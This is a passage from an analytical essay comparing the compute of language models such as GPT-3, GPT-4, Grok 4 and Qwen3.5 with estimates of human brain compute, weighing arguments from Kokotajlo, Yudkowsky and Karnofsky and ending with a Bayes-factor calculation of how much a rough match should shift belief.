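The questioner's figure of 10^15 comes from the data for *AI and Memory Wall*, an analysis of the demands that AI models place on hardware. That data lists GPT-3 at 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP for a text of 2,048 tokens. With 175 billion parameters, this is 2.06 FLOP per parameter per token, almost exactly the standard count of 2. Christiano had assumed about 1,000 tokens, which would give 4.2.

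The wording of the standard formula could also have misled someone. Kaplan and colleagues describe 2N as a number of "add-multiply operations", but the 2 already counts the addition and the multiplication separately. A reader who counts two FLOP per operation gets 4N.

The lower number also agrees with a comment under another LessWrong post, *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*. The comment put GPT-3 at about 500 billion operations per word. A word averages about one and a third tokens, so that is again roughly 2 operations per parameter per token.

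*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), a set of rough calculations about how large AI models could become, assumes around 10 FLOP per parameter each time the network runs, rather than 2. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long review of Cotra's report, she made the same assumption for her hypothetical human-level model. At one token a second, GPT-3 uses 0.035% of the central brain estimate at 2 FLOP per parameter and would use 0.175% at 10. This fivefold difference is small next to the uncertainty about the brain, but it moves GPT-3 across the 0.1% threshold for a "sizeable share". The right figure for GPT-3 is 2, so it falls below the threshold at that speed.

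### What training costs

In training, the program does more work on each token. The model first predicts the next token, which costs 2 FLOP per parameter, as it does in ordinary use. The program then goes back through the layers to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. For each parameter, it calculates how a small change in the parameter would alter the error, which takes another 2 FLOP. It also calculates how a change in the number that the parameter multiplied would alter the error, because the layer before needs that result to work out its own corrections. That takes 2 more. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the total of 6 in this way, and the formula is

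training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × number of training tokens

The 6 is an approximation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives ratios of backward to forward work from 1:1 to 3:1, depending on the layer and on how many examples the program processes together, so the multiplier could be anything from 4 to 8. Attention also adds a term during training. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, puts it at 6 × layers × context length × width per token. That is three times the compute attention takes when the model is in use, just as 6N is three times 2N.

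GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI's own total is 3.14 × 10^23, which it got by the same multiplication. The agreement therefore shows only that we have read the formula correctly, and nobody independently measured the chips' work.

The formula also leaves some work out. Developers sometimes discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, say this can cut the memory needed for those results to a fifth while using 20% more compute. They add that finding good settings often takes hundreds of trial runs, so the compute used in the final run is only a lower bound on the compute used to produce the model. These omissions probably matter little in a comparison with a brain whose compute we know only to within a factor of a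 hundred either way.

### Matching by the second

The simplest comparison assumes the model produces text as fast as a person does. Someone who types 45 words a minute produces about one token a second. At that speed, GPT-3 uses 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which is 0.035% of the brain's compute if the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s.

Typing is slow, however. People talk at about 150 words a minute, which would put GPT-3 at 0.12%. The LessWrong comment on GPT-3's cost used a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which gives 0.19%. "Near 0.1%" is a fair summary, but the choice of activity alone can change the result by a factor of five.

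This comparison needs very few assumptions. Both sides are rates, and we don't have to know how either system learned. But it does assume that a token represents the same amount of thinking for both systems. Many recent models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, which the user may never see. At one token a second, Qwen3.5 uses 0.0034% of a brain's compute, far below the lowest threshold. If it wrote 30 tokens of reasoning for each token of the answer, and delivered the answer at typing speed, it would use 0.1%.

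### Matching by the task

Counting all the compute a model uses to finish a piece of work avoids this problem, because the total includes every token the model generates along the way. The comparable figure for a person is the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by the time the person takes to do the same work.

Workplace data allow a rough estimate of the result. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Assuming 25 input tokens for each output token, it estimates that the average employee's AI tools wrote about a million tokens a day. Suppose the model had 50 billion active parameters, so that each token took 10^11 FLOP, and the day's output replaced four hours of the employee's work.

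- Model: 10^6 tokens × 10^11 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP
- Brain: 14,400 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP

The model used about 0.7% as much compute as the brain would have.

That figure counts only the tokens the model generated. Processing an input token takes about as much arithmetic as generating an output token, so including the 25 million input tokens raises the model's total to 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or 18% of the brain's. The true figure is probably between the two, since AI tools often send the model the same text repeatedly, and the computer can reuse the results of processing it the first time.

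The four-hour figure is the weakest part of this calculation. If the million tokens saved only 24 minutes of work, the model used between 7% and 180% of the compute the brain uses in that time. Token counts are easy to collect, but few come with a measurement of how much human work the tokens replaced.

For a much smaller task, we have a published total in FLOP. *FORUM* (2026), a paper on combining the answers of several AI models, used Qwen3.5 for comparison on visual grounding, the task of finding the part of a picture that a phrase describes. Qwen3.5 used 19.6 trillion FLOP per item. At 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, that is enough for about 580 tokens, which is plausible for a picture and a short phrase. If a person needs two seconds to find the object, the brain uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and the model used 1% as much.

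But Qwen3.5's average score on these items was only about 53, so we can't assume it did the work as well as a person would. The combined systems in *FORUM* scored about 55 and used 30 trillion or 62 trillion FLOP per item. Because systems with nearly equal accuracy differ this much in compute, we can't give a single compute figure for the task.

Matching by task is the most meaningful comparison when a model and a person can both finish a job to the same standard. It doesn't work for GPT-3 on most jobs that take a person four hours, because GPT-3 couldn't have completed them with any number of tokens.

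### Matching training with a lifetime

GPT-3's training total is 31% of lifetime compute, which at the central estimate is 10^24 FLOP. That is hundreds of times closer than the match by the second. The two results come from the same model and the same brain, so it is worth seeing where the difference comes from:

share of lifetime = share per second × 3 × (training tokens ÷ 10^9)

0.035% × 3 × 300 = 31.5%

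The share per second is the compute a model uses to write one token a second, multiplied by 3 and by 300. The 3 reflects that training takes three times as much compute per token as use. The 300 reflects that GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens, while thirty years contain only about a billion seconds. That is about 300 tokens for every second, and nobody hears or reads even one token a second around the clock.

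So the match is close because two large differences nearly cancel. GPT-3 used far less compute per token than a brain uses in a second, but it needed far more text than a person does. If it had learned from a billion tokens, its training would have used about 0.1% of lifetime compute. Someone on the dependence view can reply that only total compute matters, and that a smaller system may make up for its size by learning from more data. That could be right, but it is an additional claim about learning that the 31% figure doesn't establish.

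This comparison is still useful because both totals include the compute used to acquire the system's abilities, and for GPT-3 training was the compute-intensive part. A machine fast enough to run a model may be far too slow to train it, as Roadrunner was for GPT-3, so any estimate of when human-like systems could first appear has to consider training compute.

The choice of thirty years is debatable, though. Most children speak in sentences by the age of three, after about 10^8 seconds, and GPT-3's training used three times as much compute as the brain does in that time. A lifetime total also leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth and includes much brain activity unrelated to learning language.

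### Matching parameters with synapses

The last method compares parameters with synapses instead of using FLOP. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are 0.02% to 0.2% of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Qwen3.5's 397 billion are 0.04% to 0.4%. All stored parameters should count here, including idle ones, because most synapses are also idle at any moment.

Comparing a model's parameters with the brain's synapses avoids two awkward questions: how often neurons fire and how many FLOP each spike equals. But the comparison depends on the assumption that a parameter plays the same role as a synapse. Byrnes argues that the brain stores the same fact in many synapses, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

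*Fermi estimate of future training runs* estimates a parameter count from the brain's compute without that assumption. It supposes that a single run of a network does as much computing as the brain does in a second. If the brain does 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP in a second and each parameter contributes 10 FLOP per run, the network needs 10^12 to 10^16 parameters. This method reintroduces all the uncertainty about the brain's FLOP/s, and the parameter count is five times as high if each parameter contributes only 2 FLOP.

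### Four models side by side

The table below covers GPT-3, Qwen3.5 and two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4. It puts the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | Grok 4 (2025) | Qwen3.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1.75 × 10^11 | not public | not public | 1.7 × 10^10 |
| FLOP per token | 3.5 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^11 to 2 × 10^12 (rough guess) | unknown | 3.4 × 10^10 |
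| Share of brain at one token a second | 0.035% | 0.02% to 0.2% (rough guess) | unknown | 0.0034% |
| A million tokens as a share of four brain-hours | 2.4% | 1.5% to 15% (rough guess) | unknown | 0.24% |
| Training FLOP | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^25 (outside estimate) | 5 × 10^26 (outside estimate) | 10^24 per 10 trillion tokens |
| Training as a share of lifetime compute | 31% | 20 times | 500 times | 100% per 10 trillion tokens |
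| Stored parameters as a share of synapses | 0.02% to 0.2% | unknown | unknown | 0.04% to 0.4% |

All the numbers for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates from outside the companies that made them. Outside estimates of training compute often start with the hardware. For example, 25,000 chips that can each do 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, running at 35% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If there were actually twice as many chips, the total would double. An error of a factor of two or three would not be surprising, but it would barely affect a comparison in which Grok 4's training used 500 times a lifetime of brain compute.

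The figures for GPT-4 in use are much less certain. They come from solving the training formula for the number of active parameters, which means dividing the 2 × 10^25 FLOP by 6 and by the number of training tokens. The token count isn't public either, so the range in the table assumes between 3 trillion and 30 trillion. The same method is less reliable for Grok 4, because developers now use more of their training compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and the training rewards the better ones. Generating an answer takes only 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the multiplier of 6 no longer fits the whole of training.

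Qwen3.5's training compute depends on how much text Alibaba used. With 17 billion active parameters, the model reaches a brain's lifetime compute after training on about 10 trillion tokens.

Training compute rose from about a third of a human brain's lifetime compute for GPT-3 to 500 times that lifetime compute for Grok 4, while Qwen3.5 uses a tenth as much compute per token as GPT-3. A claim that AI has "passed" the brain in compute, or is still far behind it, may therefore be true for one row and false for another.

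Changing the brain estimate moves the lifetime comparison just as far:

| Brain (FLOP/s) | Lifetime compute (FLOP) | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 31 times | 2,000 times | 50,000 times |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 31% | 20 times | 500 times |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.3% | 20% | 5 times |

GPT-3's training compute closely matches a human brain's lifetime compute only if the brain estimate is near the middle of the range. With a low estimate, GPT-3 used far more than a lifetime's compute, and with a high one it used a small fraction. But for any estimate in the range, some leading model has come close to it or will have passed it as training compute grows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from GPT-3, that rate reaches 10^24 FLOP in about nine months and 10^26 in about three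 and a half years, so it crosses the upper half of the brain's range in under three years.

### Easy mistakes

**Totals and rates.** Notation probably contributed to the mix-up in the LessWrong question. Gholami and colleagues write "FLOPs" for a number of operations and "FLOPS" for operations per second, a difference they explain in a footnote, so copying a figure from their data with the wrong capitalization can change its meaning. OpenAI's unit for training compute, the petaflop/s-day, sounds like a rate but is a total. It is the number of operations performed in a day at 10^15 per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3's training took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

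**Stored and active parameters.** Using all 397 billion of Qwen3.5's stored parameters in the formula for FLOP per token, instead of only the active ones, gives 7.9 × 10^11, which is 23 times too high. The model would then appear to need more compute per token than GPT-3, when it actually needs a tenth as much. Someone who repeated this mistake across recent models could conclude that compute per token has risen steadily towards the brain's level.

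A chip can do far less computation than its top speed allows. In *FORUM*, Qwen3.5 took 1.3 seconds per item on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can do about 10^15 FLOP/s, so together they could have performed 10^16 FLOP in that time, about 500 times what the item needed. Much of the gap comes from time the chips spend waiting for data. Gholami and colleagues compared two older language models that need roughly the same number of FLOP, and found that GPT-2 ran much more slowly than BERT-Base because it writes one token at a time and must fetch its parameters from memory again for each one. An estimate of a model's compute should therefore start from its active parameters when they are public, and use the hardware only when they are not.

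GPT-3's compute is 0.035% of a brain's when measured per second and 31% when measured by training, so a person could quote the training figure to make the match look striking or the per-second figure to dismiss it. Choosing the measure to fit the claim avoids this. The method-bound claim is about how much compute a network needs to do what people do, so the right measure is compute per task, or per second when no good task is available. The arrival claim is about when such networks first become possible to build, so training compute is the better test. For GPT-3, the match is therefore closer for the arrival claim, and only about 0.1% for the method-bound claim.

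## Reasons to expect a match and reasons to call it an accident

A rough match between a model's compute and the brain's is meaningful only if there was a reason to expect one. Some people think similar abilities should need similar amounts of compute. Others think the two amounts are largely unrelated, and a few see no match in the same models.

### The argument for dependence

We can write the dependence view as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

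1. Evolution pressed brains to be economical, so a brain probably doesn't spend thousands of times more computation than its work requires.
2. Brains and trained neural networks face similar problems. Both have to find patterns in what they take in and use them to predict what comes next.
3. Neither is likely to be many orders of magnitude more efficient than the other at solving those problems.
4. So networks should reach human-like ability at roughly the brain's level of compute.

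The first premise rests on how much energy brains use. An adult's brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, so an ancestor who could think equally well with a brain that used less energy would have needed less food. This pressure to save energy was also pressure to save arithmetic, because every spike uses energy and the usual estimate of the brain's compute is largely a count of spikes. The premise is limited, though, because evolution could make neurons fire less often but couldn't replace them with parts that work a million times faster.

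Some neuroscientists partly support the second premise. They hypothesise that the brain, like an artificial neural network, learns by reducing some measure of error. But they also think the brain uses many such measures, which differ between brain areas and change as a child grows. And they think its structure is suited to its problems before learning begins. A language model, by contrast, starts with random parameters and spends most of its training on one task, predicting the next token.

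The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which contains two claims. The first is that networks can't match brains with far less compute. The first premise supports this claim, because if the brain wastes little compute, a network can't save much. The second claim is that networks don't need far more compute than brains, which depends on the skill of human engineers. The best short defence of this second claim appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long attack on forecasts that use brain compute. Yudkowsky suggests that a forecaster could have said that engineers are "not that incompetent compared to biology", and so would need only one or two orders of magnitude more compute than the brain.

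A system with the full range of human ability that ran on much less than 0.1% of the brain's compute would refute the first claim. The second already looks doubtful for training. By outside estimates, xAI used about 500 times a brain's lifetime compute to train Grok 4. If Grok 4 was still less capable than a person overall, its training was hundreds of times less efficient than a human life, at least on the central brain estimate. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the factor falls to 5, which is well within what the premise allows.

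### What the history of flight adds

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares today's arguments about AI with an imagined argument about flying machines in the late 1800s, when people were also trying to build something that nature had already produced. A sceptic of that period could have correctly pointed out that birds flap their wings and that nobody knew how they soared for long distances or steered without crashing, but people still managed to fly.

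Kokotajlo argues that the "key variable" for powered flight was the engine's power-to-weight ratio. He suspected this before he had any data. Halfway through his first draft, he checked the engine of the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant to collect figures for other engines. The resulting graph shows engines improving over the decades and catching up with bird muscle at about the time powered flight arrives. He concludes that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, though insight and experiment determined who invented it.

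Kokotajlo's reasoning is that extra power makes working designs easier to find. If engines had been a hundred times as powerful for their weight, people could have flown in crude craft held up by rotors, without needing the Wrights' discoveries. He doesn't claim that any design would work with enough power. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would still have failed with a hundred times the power.

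For AI, he suggests that the key variables are the size of the network and how long it is trained. When he wrote, the largest network was about a thousandth of the brain's size. The optimist in his dialogue thinks that once people can train a brain-sized network for the equivalent of a human lifetime, working out the remaining details should take a few years at most.

He also argues that the brain's intricacy doesn't show that a simpler design would fail, because evolution would have produced an intricate brain either way. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of the brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough. A brain that large would use ten times the energy and make birth much harder, and a childhood ten times longer would leave more time for predators to kill the child. To show that AI is far off, a sceptic therefore has to name a feature that AI needs and that engineers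 won't soon work out.

This is a good reply to the sceptic, but it weakens the case for a close match. If evolution's refinements save a factor of ten in size and another ten in training, a crude network needs a hundred times the brain's lifetime compute. The analogy with flight then suggests only that human-like AI becomes possible around brain scale or above it, which is a weaker conclusion than that of the numbered argument.

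The analogy is weakest in its choice of key variables. A bird and an aeroplane have to stay up in the same air, and an engine has to lift its own weight too. An engineer can calculate the power needed from the weight, the wings and the speed. Nobody has a similar law that gives the FLOP needed to write an essay. Kokotajlo says in an appendix that he hasn't explained why size and training time should be the key variables, and that he has deliberately left open how to measure them. GPT-3 could be 0.02% to 0.2% of a brain if its parameters are compared with synapses, or 31% if its training compute is compared with the compute a brain uses in a lifetime.

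Anyone forecasting flight would also have had to choose what to measure. Aeroplanes have never needed to be nearly as energy-efficient as birds, as Kokotajlo himself points out, so a forecaster in 1895 who treated efficiency as the key variable would have expected human flight to take much longer than it did.

The Wrights' machine had an engine of about 9,000 watts and weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, or 26 watts per kilogram. In 1979 a man pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel. It weighed about 100 kilograms with him aboard and needed about 300 watts, or 3 watts per kilogram. Better design and lighter materials had cut the power needed per kilogram to about a ninth. So powered flight first arrived at roughly the power per kilogram that birds need and later needed much less, which is the pattern the arrival claim implies for AI. This history doesn't support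 the necessity claim.

Kokotajlo calls his evidence weak and wants to see more cases in which people tried to design something with a natural counterpart. If most of those inventions arrived well before or well after engineers matched nature on some obvious resource, flight would look like a lucky example.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thinks the whole comparison is a mistake. He argues this in an imagined dialogue with several forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988. The dialogue is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

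He argues that the timing of AGI depends on how much compute people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much compute AGI takes at each level of knowledge. We can graph the available compute, but we know almost nothing about how much AGI requires at each level of knowledge. The brain gives us a single data point, from a process very unlike engineering. The compute required falls as knowledge grows, while the compute available rises. AGI becomes possible when the available compute reaches the required amount, which could be above or below the brain's level.

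A made-up example shows how this could produce a match by accident. Suppose the training compute a company can afford is 10^18 FLOP in 2000 and grows tenfold every four years. Suppose also that the compute required for human-like AI falls tenfold every four years, but we don't know where it starts.

| Compute required in 2000 (FLOP) | Year supply meets requirement | Compute at that point (FLOP) |
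|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2008 | 10^20 |
| 10^30 | 2024 | 10^24 |
| 10^34 | 2032 | 10^26 |

In the middle row, the first human-like system uses exactly the central estimate of a brain's lifetime compute, although the brain played no part in the calculation. The starting requirements differ by twelve orders of magnitude, but the compute used by the first systems differs by only six, because nobody can build a system with compute they can't afford. An accidental near-match is therefore more likely than the range of conceivable requirements suggests.

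Yudkowsky's best-known illustration uses energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AGI should need 20 watts, or that it should have arrived as soon as computers could draw that much power. He thinks comparing computation is just as misguided, because "the resource gets consumed differently". The difference is obvious for energy because we know how food powers neurons and electricity powers chips, but he says we know too little about how either brains or AI use computation to see how different they are.

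What we know about neurons supports Yudkowsky's claim that brains and AI compute differently. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes cells of many different forms, each with thousands of connections, whose behaviour depends on molecules that the nervous system releases at precise times. An artificial neuron mostly multiplies and adds. But two systems can work very differently and still need similar resources, as birds and aeroplanes did with power. To conclude that we can infer little about one compute figure from the other, Yudkowsky also needs the differences to change the total by many orders of magnitude, in a direction we can't predict.

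He does offer reasons to think they are large, at least in one direction. He is confident that someone who really understood the problem could build a human-level mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. Neurons are slow, and even a fast one typically fires no more than about 200 times a second. By a well-known rule of thumb in neuroscience, anything the brain does at the speed of perception must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of things in parallel. A fast chip can imitate 1,000 simultaneous steps by doing them one after another, but a slow parallel machine generally can't do 1,000 sequential steps at once. Some work that takes neurons a huge number of operations should therefore take a chip relatively few.

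This argument is strong against the necessity claim but weaker against the method-bound claim, because today's networks hardly use the chip's advantage when they produce a single token. GPT-3 passes each token through 96 layers with two main steps in each, or about 200 steps in sequence, which is only about twice the brain's 100. Models that write out long chains of reasoning take many more steps in sequence, but each token still requires a full pass through the network.

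His other main reason is that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computation. A commenter on LessWrong disputed the figure. Even if it is right, it describes the energy used per operation, and a brain could use far more energy than necessary on each operation while performing very few unnecessary operations. The figure is at most a hint that evolution leaves large inefficiencies in place.

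Yudkowsky also thinks forecasters make their ranges so wide that they can't fail. One of his characters defends a range from 10^7 operations a second, at which AGI is unlikely, to 10^19, at which its absence would be surprising. Yudkowsky replies that with such a range it is "more likely and less amusing to hit somewhere inside it by coincidence". His own view is open to a similar complaint, because if the compute required could be anything, no result would count against it either. He does mention one test, though. He says that if having as much compute as a brain were nearly enough, supercomputers should already do better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. If AI compute matched brain compute for several abilities, each compared with its own share of the brain, he would find that hard to explain.

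### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in defence of Cotra's report, which his organisation had commissioned. He accepted that a forecast based on watts would be silly as things stand, but described a world in which he would take one seriously. In that world:

- researchers could separate the power that does useful computing from the power that goes to waste;
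- AI would get steadily better as it used more of this power;
- its power use would only now be coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's;
- it would only now be succeeding at tasks like vision and speech, which mattered in evolution and which programmers had never managed to write rules for;
- it would have shown insect-like abilities at around insect levels of power;
- and there would be no better measure available.

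He thinks computation comes close to meeting this description. One reason to prefer it to power is that moving GPT-3 to a newer chip that uses half the energy changes neither the number of FLOP nor the quality of the text. But a better algorithm can also cut the FLOP without changing ability, and Yudkowsky expects both the computation and the power required to keep falling. The disagreement is over how much of today's computation could be eliminated, like waste heat, without losing ability. If AGI arrives in the next few decades, Karnofsky would not bet on the first one's software being well over 100 times as efficient as the brain's. A generally capable system running on well under 1% of the brain's compute would prove him wrong, provided the brain estimate is right.

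Karnofsky also says that Yudkowsky misreads the purpose of the brain figures, which is mainly to provide a rough upper limit on the compute needed. He argues that if people can afford enough compute to build a human-like mind by brute force, somebody will probably have done so by then or found a cheaper way, which need not have anything in common with a brain. In a later comment, he wrote that "A and B are very different" doesn't refute the guess that B will need no more compute than A.

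That is a reasonable defence of Cotra's report. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that the report's central date in the 2050s now looks too late, as one might expect of an upper limit. But the defence gives much less support to the dependence view. An upper limit implies that human-like AI should appear at or below a certain level of compute, which is equally consistent with a system at 10% of that level and one at a millionth. To predict a match, Karnofsky also needs his belief that human scientists can use computation about as efficiently as the brain does. He offers this as a plausible starting assumption, with little evidence for it.

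In the comments, one reader compared evolution and human research to two paths through the space of possible minds, and asked why the resources one path required should be evidence about the other. Another replied that the paths are connected because AI researchers have partly reverse-engineered the brain. History gives this reply some support. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped make neural networks practical, first wanted to simulate one in the 1970s as a tool for studying the brain (CBS News, *“Godfather of Artificial Intelligence” Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI*, 2023). If engineers borrowed the brain's general way of computing, they may also have borrowed its need for large amounts of computation. In that case a match would not be an accident, but we would learn from it about neural networks and very little about minds built on other principles.

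### Chips, text, money and the transformer

Few authors explicitly argue that the match is a pure accident. Yudkowsky comes closest, but he argues that the brain's compute is uninformative, which doesn't explain why the two amounts are close. If the match is an accident, the most plausible explanation is that the same developments made AI capable and made it need a lot of compute, at a time when the amounts involved happened to be near the brain's.

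In the 2010s, chips designed for video games made the arithmetic of neural networks cheap, and the internet held far more text than anyone had collected before. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, which could make good use of both the chips and the text. Investors were also willing to pay for larger and larger models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP because it had the money, chips and text to do so, not because of anything known about the brain.

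Yudkowsky notes that in 2007 the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. He says the team didn't train one big model instead because there was no standard way yet to get better results from far more computation. Wider networks helped little and deeper ones didn't work, so having more compute made little difference until somebody found a method that could use large amounts of it.

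On this account, the match is mostly an accident of timing. Serious estimates of the brain's lifetime compute range from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. If the compute that a company can afford doubles every two years, crossing that range takes about 27 years. Any breakthrough within those years would have produced a model whose training compute "matched" the brain's.

The common-cause explanation does not easily account for the fact that ability depends on compute even when everything else stays the same. OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with the same method and the same amount of text, and the larger versions were generally better. Compute therefore contributed to the improvement and did not just accompany its other causes.

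But a supporter of the accident view can accept that the eight models show more compute bringing more ability. The dependence view also needs the point where ability becomes "human-like" to have to lie near the brain's compute, and the models don't show that. It is also hard to say where that point is. GPT-2 had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters and could already write fluent paragraphs in 2019. If people had been as impressed by GPT-2 as they later were by GPT-3, the supposed match would have been worse by a factor of more than a hundred.

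To tell the two explanations apart, we need to look at abilities that AI gained when chips, data and budgets were different. If AI gained a simpler ability years earlier, using about as much compute as the smaller part of the brain responsible for it, a common cause in the 2010s would not explain the pattern. The case for dependence would be much less convincing if AI gained simpler abilities at compute levels unrelated to the brain's.

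### Is there a match to explain?

Some people are struck by how small language models are compared with the brain. One LessWrong commenter compared the brain's 10^14 synapses with GPT-4, which many people believe has about 10^12 parameters. Because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, the commenter made the comparison fairer by reducing GPT-4's count to the 10^10 to 10^11 parameters that might remain after removing its less useful connections. By that count, GPT-4 was showing signs of general intelligence with three or four orders of magnitude fewer connections than the brain, a number the commenter found "astonishingly low".

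Another reader suggested that the brain needs extra computation to control a body, because muscles require responses within milliseconds. The commenter had already doubted that this could account for most of the brain, and then thought of a different correction. GPT-4's attention mechanism applies the same parameters to many places in the text, so perhaps each parameter should count more than once. This correction shrank the gap to two or three orders of magnitude, though GPT-4's size is a guess.

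Hinton has made a similar observation about knowledge. He told CBS News that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knows far more than any one person. He took this as a sign that chatbots have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". Fortune (2023) reported an earlier interview in which he said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human.

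If Hinton is right, there is reason to doubt the third premise of the dependence argument, that neither system should be many orders of magnitude more efficient than the other. A chatbot that stores hundreds of times more knowledge than a brain in a hundredth of the connections would be more than 10,000 times as efficient per connection.

However, the calculation leaves out training. An outside estimate puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 2 × 10^13 FLOP per connection if the model has a trillion connections. A brain at the central estimate performs 10^24 FLOP in thirty years across 10^14 synapses, or 10^10 FLOP per synapse. So the model received about 2,000 times as much computation per connection. It may have had far more practice, with no better method of learning. Hinton's more recent remarks fit this reading. According to a summary in BriefRead's *Is AI Hiding Its Full Power?*,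 he said in a 2026 interview that the brain and AI solve slightly different problems, because the brain has far more connections and much less experience.

Knowing a lot is also only one ability. GPT-4 could recall facts from more subjects than any person, but it often failed at long tasks that competent adults complete. Its small size suggests that a network can store facts in surprisingly few connections, but doesn't show whether judgement and planning can be stored in as few. The commenter recognised this, asking whether general intelligence is much easier than the brain suggests or much harder than GPT-4 suggests. If models with about a trillion connections come to do everything a person can, then the gap is real and the dependence view is wrong about size by a factor of at least 100. If models have to grow a hundredfold first, then GPT-4 looked so small only because people overrated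 what it could do.

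## How far a rough match should change a belief

An observation supports one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. GPT-3's closeness to the brain is good evidence for the dependence view only if such closeness was much less likely under the accident view. The Bayes factor measures the strength of this evidence by how many times more probable the observation is under one view than under the other.

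Suppose you are expecting a parcel and don't know which of two couriers has it. One always delivers between 2 and 3 in the afternoon. The other is equally likely to deliver in any hour of a ten-hour day. The parcel arrives at 2.20. The afternoon courier had a 100% chance of coming in that hour and the all-day courier had a 10% chance, so the Bayes factor is 10 in favour of the afternoon courier.

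Your new odds are your starting odds multiplied by the factor. If you thought the two couriers equally likely, the odds that the afternoon courier brought the parcel are now 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If you knew that the all-day courier handles 20 times as many parcels, the odds on the afternoon courier start at 1 to 20 and rise to 10 to 20, a probability of 33%. The all-day courier is still more likely to have brought it.

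*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) traces the method to Harold Jeffreys, who developed it in the 1930s to weigh the evidence for scientific theories. Navarro and Foxcroft adapt a scale from that paper in their statistics textbook, where a Bayes factor of 1 to 3 is negligible evidence, 3 to 20 is positive and 20 to 150 is strong. An observation with a factor of exactly 1 should not change anyone's belief. When Kokotajlo dismisses the brain's intricacy as evidence that AI will be hard, he is claiming that its Bayes factor is close to 1.

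### The calculation for GPT-3

The following calculation is an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions.

- **The observation:** GPT-3 runs at 2.5 orders of magnitude below the brain. This is the middle of Christiano's estimate of two to three orders.
- **The dependence view:** the first human-like ability should appear about one order below the brain, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders. The probability follows a bell curve, with about two-thirds of it between 2.5 orders below the brain and half an order above.
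- **The accident view:** the compute required could fall anywhere in a span of 20 orders, with each order equally likely.

Since compute can take any value, we compare probability densities, meaning the probability per order of magnitude at the point where GPT-3 falls. For the accident view, this is 1/20, or 0.05. For the dependence view, GPT-3 is 1.5 orders from the centre of the curve, which is one standard deviation:

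density = 1 ÷ (1.5 × √(2π)) × e^(−1/2) = 0.266 × 0.607 ≈ 0.16

The Bayes factor is 0.16 ÷ 0.05, or about 3. Someone who gave the dependence view a 50% chance should raise it to about 75%, and someone who gave it 20% should raise it to about 43%. That would be worthwhile evidence, though it is on the border of "negligible" on the textbook's scale.

The range of 20 orders of magnitude has a published precedent. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considered spreading probability evenly across the orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP for the compute needed to develop AGI. The low end is the compute a brain performs in two weeks, and the high end is an estimate of the compute performed by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. These are totals for development, while the 2.5 orders of magnitude for GPT-3 come from comparing two rates, so only the width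 of Davidson's range applies here.

A wider span makes the match look more impressive. The LessWrong questioner was struck by the match because conceivable amounts of compute go up to 10^100 and beyond. If the accident view's probability were spread over 100 orders of magnitude, its density would be 0.01 per order and the factor would be 16. But nobody seriously expected AI to need 10^90 FLOP/s, so a factor calculated against a view that takes such amounts seriously shows very little.

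### Only affordable requirements can be discovered

Suppose you can take in parcels only between 1 and 4, when you are at home. Of the parcels you take in yourself, those from the all-day courier arrive evenly over three hours instead of ten. Their chance of arriving in any one of those hours rises from 10% to 33%, so the factor in favour of the afternoon courier falls from 10 to 3.

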